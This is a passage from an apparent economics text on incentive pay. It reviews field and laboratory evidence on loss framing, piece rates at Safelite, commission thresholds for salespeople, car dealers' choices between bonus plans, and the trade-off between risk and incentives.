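Ferraro and Tracy think the gap between laboratory and workplace results has more to do with small samples and selective publication than with students being more loss averse than workers, or with an hour's experiment missing something about real jobs. They found signs that laboratory experiments with weak results were less likely to be published. Their own experiment, designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier ones, found an effect about a third as large as the laboratory average.

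Small samples and selective publication together exaggerate published effects. Suppose the true effect is 0.12 standard deviations and an experimenter compares two groups of 50 people. The difference she measures has a standard error of 0.2, so it is statistically significant only if it is larger than about 0.39. Fewer than one such experiment in ten would find a difference that large. If journals published only the significant results, the average published effect would be more than three times the true one. She would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.12 four times out of five.

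This cannot explain the whole gap, because 0.12 is still well above 0.02. Some of the rest may come from differences between jobs and laboratory tasks. A subject who adds numbers or moves sliders can respond to a stronger incentive only by working harder, whereas a car dealer can also change which cars he sells and when. The teachers' results suggest that the effect may also wear off, which an hour-long experiment cannot detect. Because the average field effect is so close to zero, an employer has little reason to expect much from rewording a bonus.

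### Who takes the job

All these trials assigned schemes to people who already had their jobs. In the warehouse trial, workers joined the firm before they learned which group they were in, and the two groups were equally likely to leave. The comparison therefore isolates how a given set of people respond to a scheme. It does not show who would apply to a firm known for that scheme or stay there for years, and the participation constraint concerns that decision to join or stay.

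Loss framing motivates the agent in the example above more than gain framing does, but it also makes the job less attractive to him. If he works hard and earns his bonus of 3 five times out of six, the bonus is worth 5 to him on average when it is described as a gain. It is worth 1.5 when it is described as a loss to avoid, because he is sometimes disappointed and never pleasantly surprised. The principal may therefore have to raise his base pay to keep him. A trial that holds the workforce fixed measures the extra effort but not this cost.

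Ferraro and Tracy asked participants in their experiment which contract they preferred, and most chose the one that described the bonus as a gain. Loss framing detectably affected productivity only among the roughly 20 percent who preferred the loss-framed contract. If workers could choose between employers, those who respond to loss framing might seek it out. A firm that used it could then see a larger effect than it would in a trial on its existing staff, but it would also have fewer applicants.

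Opaque schemes may also affect which workers stay. Workers who notice that their targets rise with their output can hold back and earn their bonuses with less effort, so they may find the firm more attractive than other workers do. Over time, a scheme that depends on nobody noticing this ratchet could retain more of the people who do. The warehouse trials, which lasted twelve weeks for each group of new hires and ten months for the whole workforce, were too short to show whether this happens.

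## Evidence from firms' own pay records

Pay records can show who joins a firm and who leaves when its contract changes, which trials on existing staff largely miss. They also cover stakes that few experimenters could afford, often over years instead of weeks. Because the firms chose these contracts, the records are evidence about principals as well as agents.

Long pay records help because workers' first reactions to a new contract can be misleading. *Anatomy of a Contract Change* follows tea pluckers on an Indian plantation whose new contract removed a penalty for low output and raised the output at which the existing piece rates began. Classical theory predicts that output will stay the same or fall after such a change. Output per worker rose by more than 80 percent at first, but the gain disappeared in the following months. An experiment that ended after a few weeks would have looked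 like strong evidence against the theory.

The main weakness of pay records is that firms do not assign contracts at random. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects* uses nearly six months of payroll data from a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that paid the same workers both piece rates and fixed wages, so differences between workers cannot explain the difference in output. But the firm decided when to use each kind of pay. Suppose a worker on a fixed wage would plant 1,000 trees a day on soft ground and 700 on stony ground, and the firm pays piece rates only on soft ground. If piece rates raise output by 10 percent, the records will show 1,100 trees a day under piece rates and 700 under fixed wages, a gap of 57 percent that is mostly due to the soil. The study therefore models the firm's choice of pay system along with the workers' effort. This removes the bias only if the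 model is right, including its assumption that the firm chooses optimally.

### Switching to piece rates

The best-known study of this kind concerns Safelite Glass, an American company that installs car windshields. In 1994 and 1995, under new management, the company gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly their old wage.

To illustrate what theory predicts, suppose that installing *e* windshields a day costs a worker 10*e*²/A in effort, where A is his ability. The old contract pays 80 a day and requires two windshields. The new one pays 40 per windshield, with a minimum of 80 a day.

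| Ability | Windshields, daily wage | Payoff after effort | Windshields, piece rate | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 4 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 67 | 6 | 120 |

If the ablest worker can get a payoff of 90 elsewhere, he takes this job only under the piece rate. Average output then rises from 2 to 3 because the second worker works harder, and from 3 to 4 because the ablest worker joins. The gap between the best and worst workers also widens.

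Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) reported a 44 percent rise in output per worker at Safelite, using records of about 3,000 workers over 19 months. According to Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021), about half of the rise came from greater effort and half from a change in who worked there. Lazear's 1996 working paper of the same title had put the rise at 36 percent and attributed the change in workforce to better hiring and lower turnover among the most productive installers. It also found that the firm passed on about half of each worker's extra output in higher wages.

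The new managers may have changed other things too, but because the switch was gradual, workers who had moved to piece rates can be compared with those who had not. The installers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the firm may not have. In 1996 Lazear argued that firms settle on the pay system whose benefits exceed its costs. In the published article, he concluded that Safelite had apparently been using the wrong system, because profits rose after the change.

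### Salespeople who time their deals

Many software companies pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their total sales for the period and drops back when a new period begins. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 15 percent above that. A salesperson who has already sold $500,000 has a customer willing to sign a $350,000 deal next quarter.

1. If he waits, the deal counts toward next quarter's first $500,000 and earns him $17,500.
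2. If he offers a further 20 percent off to get a signature now, the price falls to $280,000 and he earns 15 percent of that, or $42,000.
3. He gains $24,500. The company loses $70,000 in revenue and pays him the extra $24,500 as well.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor gave larger discounts when they gained from closing a deal in the current quarter, which cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. The data cover almost 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of around $350,000, according to Kwak (2014) in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. Larkin calculated what each deal would have earned the salesperson if it had closed a quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the discount the customer got. Deliberate price discrimination by the vendor does not explain the pattern.

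These salespeople understood their contract very well. They could read the value of a deal off a commission table and had thousands of dollars at stake, whereas the warehouse workers had to work out the ratchet for themselves. The vendor loses money because its salespeople optimize, and a constant commission rate would remove their reason to shift deals. The rising rate might still be worth its cost if it makes salespeople work harder all year, but a study of prices and timing cannot show whether it does.

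Managers respond to thresholds too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers with their own quotas at 244 firms. A manager close to his quota gains from keeping a weak salesperson instead of leaving the position empty, and from lowering that person's quota. Benson estimates that these incentives explain 13 to 15 percent of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

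### Redesigning a sales plan

If agents respond this closely to their contract, a principal should be able to predict how they will respond to a different one. Misra and Nair, two marketing researchers, tested this with an American maker of contact lenses. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) describes the old plan as a salary plus a commission on quarterly sales between a quota and a ceiling. Under such a plan, a salesperson who has reached the ceiling or has no hope of reaching the quota has no reason to make another sale. Good sales could also raise a salesperson's later quotas.

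The two researchers had complete sales and pay records for 87 salespeople over three years. They could not see effort, so they inferred it.

1. They estimated how each person's sales varied with the distance to the quota and the time left in the quarter, and took this as a measure of effort.
2. They looked for the cost of effort and the dislike of risk that would make this pattern the best plan for someone who thinks ahead.
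3. With those figures they computed what the same person would do under other pay plans, none of which raised quotas after good sales, and how much profit the firm would make.

The company then introduced a new pay plan based on the researchers' recommendations. Salespeople changed their behavior as the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9 percent, or about $12 million a year.

A correct prediction about a contract that nobody had yet worked under is much better evidence for a model than a good fit to old data. The 9 percent is weaker evidence because other market changes may have contributed to it, although the researchers think the 2009–2010 recession makes it an underestimate. They also excluded five people with less than two years at the firm, to avoid confusing learning with effort, so the result applies to experienced staff. And they compared a set of plausible plans without solving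 for the optimal one. The rational-agent model was good enough to find a better contract, which is easier than finding the best one.

*Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* applies a similar method to another sales force and finds that bonuses for meeting targets during the year helped weak performers by keeping them on pace for their annual quotas.

### Thresholds that work as goals

*Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) uses daily sales from 2016 to study 103 small menswear stores in China, where a rising commission rate had a different effect. Each store has a team of two to seven people who earn commission on the whole store's monthly sales. The team's target is its sales in the same month of the previous year. Reaching it brings each member $18.76, about 3.5 percent of a month's pay, and multiplies the commission rate by 1.5. The rate rises to 1.8 times its starting level at 1.3 times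 the target, and to twice its starting level at 1.6 times the target, with no lump sum at either point.

Theory predicts that teams will often stop just past the target, where they earn a lump sum, but not at the two higher thresholds, where the pay per sale rises. Suppose a sale pays 10 below one of these thresholds and 12 above it. A team that finds it worthwhile to make the last sale for 10 should usually want the next one for 12. It stops at the threshold only if the effort per sale jumps from below 10 to above 12 at that point. Teams should therefore finish the month either short of the threshold or well beyond it.

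Kuhn and Yu compared the last day of the month, in stores less than three days' worth of sales from a threshold, with other days. The table gives the chance that a day's sales fall in the $100 range containing the threshold.

| Threshold | Usual chance | Increase on the last day of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Target (lump sum and higher rate) | 10.3% | 9.2 points |
| 1.3 times the target (higher rate only) | 7.7% | 11.4 points |
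| 1.6 times the target (higher rate only) | 5.9% | 14.9 points |

Teams thus aimed for the two higher thresholds as if they carried a bonus. On last days, average sales were 41 percent higher when the target was within reach and 33 percent higher when the next threshold was within reach, so the pattern did not come from holding back.

Money does not seem to explain why sales teams stopped at the commission thresholds. The firm does not dismiss salespeople for poor results, and it promoted only one team leader to its head office that year. Staff cannot change prices or easily postpone a sale, and sales did not dip early in the following month. Confusion about the commission rates is also unlikely, because monthly pay slips set out the calculation and teams with longer experience stopped at the thresholds more often. Two-person teams did not stop at them, and the pattern grew stronger with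 team size. Kuhn and Yu conclude that teams use the thresholds as shared goals, which help larger groups keep everyone working. The pay slips label the four ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb".

Loss aversion could also produce this pattern if it were strong enough and workers treated a threshold as a reference point, but it would not by itself explain why larger teams respond more. The evidence for the highest threshold is weaker than it appears in the table, since few stores came near that threshold and monthly totals do not cluster there.

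The software vendor and the clothing firm both paid a commission rate that rose with sales. Software salespeople could choose the price and date of a deal, so the rising rate cost their employer revenue. The clothing firm's store staff controlled little besides their effort, and the rising rate seems to have increased it.

### Dealers who choose the wrong contract

In most of these cases, the principal offers one contract and the agent decides how hard to work. A principal who cannot tell which contract suits each agent may offer several and let the agents choose, but this works only if they choose well. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, tested this with the dealers of a large American car manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. At the start of each year, dealers could pay a fee to join one of two bonus plans or stay out. These were the bonuses per car in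 2017.

| Month's sales compared with the same month a year earlier | High plan ($40,000 fee) | Low plan ($20,000 fee) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | $0 | $0 |
| 95% to 100% | $100 | $50 |
| 100% to 106% | $200 | $150 |
| 106% to 120% | $500 | $350 |
| Above 120% | $600 | $400 |

A dealer who sells 30 cars every month and always slightly beats the previous year earns $32,000 after the fee from the high plan and $34,000 from the low one. At 50 cars a month, the dealer earns $80,000 from the high plan and $70,000 from the low one. Larger dealers should therefore choose the high plan, and most did.

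In 20 percent of cases, however, the dealer would have earned more from another option. The average loss was $18,453 a year, and in the worst tenth of cases it was $58,138. Dealers most often erred by aiming too low. The high plan would have been better than the dealer's choice in 11.9 percent of all cases, staying out in 7.3 percent, and the low plan in 0.9 percent.

These figures are based on what happened after the choice, so they count some bad luck as error. Huffman and colleagues therefore asked what a dealer would have had to expect for the choice to make sense. Among those who lost $50,000 to $60,000 by taking the low plan, the typical dealer would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27 percent, a drop that occurred in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

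Risk aversion may explain some of the rest. In 2018 and 2019, the high plan had exactly twice the fee and twice the bonuses of the low one. A dealer who cared only about average profit should have taken the high plan or none, but a risk-averse dealer might have preferred the low plan, which carried half the risk. Loss aversion, pessimism and inattention would have the same effect, and Huffman and colleagues think inattention is the most likely explanation.

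Dealers made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, as models of random mistakes predict. Those who stood to gain $100,000 or more from the high plan rarely chose the low one. But when the low plan was better by about $20,000, around half still took the high one. If mistakes were only random, fewer than half would have chosen the worse plan, so something else attracted dealers to the high plan. It may have been optimism, or a belief among some dealers that the manufacturer wanted them to take it.

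Mistakes were less common where competition was stronger. The rate was 11.6 percent in markets where the largest dealer had about 4 percent of sales and 22.9 percent where it had about 72 percent. This is consistent with the argument, long made by Friedman and other economists, that competition makes such errors unimportant because firms that make them go out of business. The same dealers also tended to choose better when their own market became more competitive, though only two of the four measures of competition gave a clear result. Competition was not randomly assigned, so a local change that affected both competition and management could still explain these patterns.

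Leaving out the 461 dealers that closed barely changed the estimates, which suggests that competition made the surviving dealers pay more attention rather than driving out the careless ones. Even in the most competitive quarter of cases, dealers chose wrongly 17 percent of the time, and their average loss from a wrong choice was almost as large as in less competitive cases. Experience may also help, because dealers that opened during the period chose wrongly 33 percent of the time.

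### Whether riskier jobs carry weaker incentives

Pay records give mixed support to the classical prediction that incentives should be weaker when results are noisier. Canice Prendergast reviewed the evidence in 2002, including studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees, and found that greater uncertainty more often went with stronger incentives than with weaker ones.

In Prendergast's explanation, both parties are rational. When the work is predictable, the principal knows what needs doing, so she can tell the agent what to do and check that he does it. When it is unpredictable, she has to leave decisions to him, and she pays him by results so that he uses that freedom well. Incentives are therefore stronger when the work is less predictable, even if the agent dislikes risk.

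Sorting can also hide the trade-off between risk and incentives. If people who tolerate risk choose risky jobs, pay records can show no relation between the two even though every contract follows the formula for the best share. For example, with an effort cost of 1, the formula gives a share of 1/2 to a worker whose risk aversion r is 1 in a job whose noise σ² is 1. It gives the same share in a job where σ² is 4 if the worker's r is 1/4.

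More recent data from Hungary fit the classical prediction better. Reizer (2025), in *The incentive effect of bonuses on firm performance*, combined wage surveys with company accounts for 2003 to 2018. Firms with very stable revenue paid bonuses to about 55 percent of their workers, while those with the most volatile revenue paid them to about 40 percent. But the volatility of a firm's revenue is only a rough guide to the risk in one employee's results, and the share of workers who get a bonus does not show how strongly the bonus depends on effort. Firms with unstable revenue may also have less money for bonuses.

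Reizer then uses revenue volatility to estimate how bonuses affect productivity, assuming that volatility affects productivity only through bonuses. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a firm would become two to four times as productive if it went from paying nobody a bonus to paying everybody one. Safelite's productivity rose 44 percent after a much more thorough change in pay, so volatile revenue probably harms productivity in other ways too. The link between risk and bonuses is therefore more credible than Reizer's estimate of the effect of bonuses.

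### Why simple contracts are common

Several models of imperfect agents and poorly informed principals recommend simple contracts, but the contracts in firms' pay records are only partly simple. The popularity of bonuses and commissions is therefore limited evidence that firms take such problems into account. Kuhn and Yu cite surveys in which 72 to 80 percent of firms paid their salespeople bonuses, 89 percent set quotas and 53 percent of sales plans had rising commission rates. Each of these rules is easy to state, but the incentives they create together are harder to work out. A constant commission rate, which protects a principal against unknown actions and discourages gaming, is far from universal.

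The form of a contract is also poor evidence of why a firm chose it. A single bonus can be optimal for a rational agent with limited liability, a loss-averse agent or an agent who faces ambiguity. A rising commission rate might suit agents who overrate their chances. Larkin raises the possibility that such plans attract overconfident salespeople and make them work harder than is good for them, but we cannot conclude from the plans' popularity alone that firms chose them for that reason.

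When managers explain their pay plans, they mostly give reasons that have little to do with what workers can understand. Managers at the Chinese clothing firm said that they use the target to show each store what they expect of it, and that the rising rates match what other local retailers offer and help to keep good salespeople. Only the first reason has much to do with workers' understanding. Kwak, who worked in the software industry, attributes its sales plans largely to custom and suspects that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as a pay cut. State franchise laws required the car manufacturer to treat its dealers alike, so it could not tailor its terms to each of them.

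A contract's survival also doesn't prove that it suits the people who work under it. Kuhn and Yu point out that the clothing firm's type of plan has withstood time and competition, but Safelite's hourly wage and the lens maker's quotas had also lasted until the firms replaced them and did better. The clearest case of a firm taking its workers' limited understanding into account is the warehouse company that would not make its moving targets clearer.
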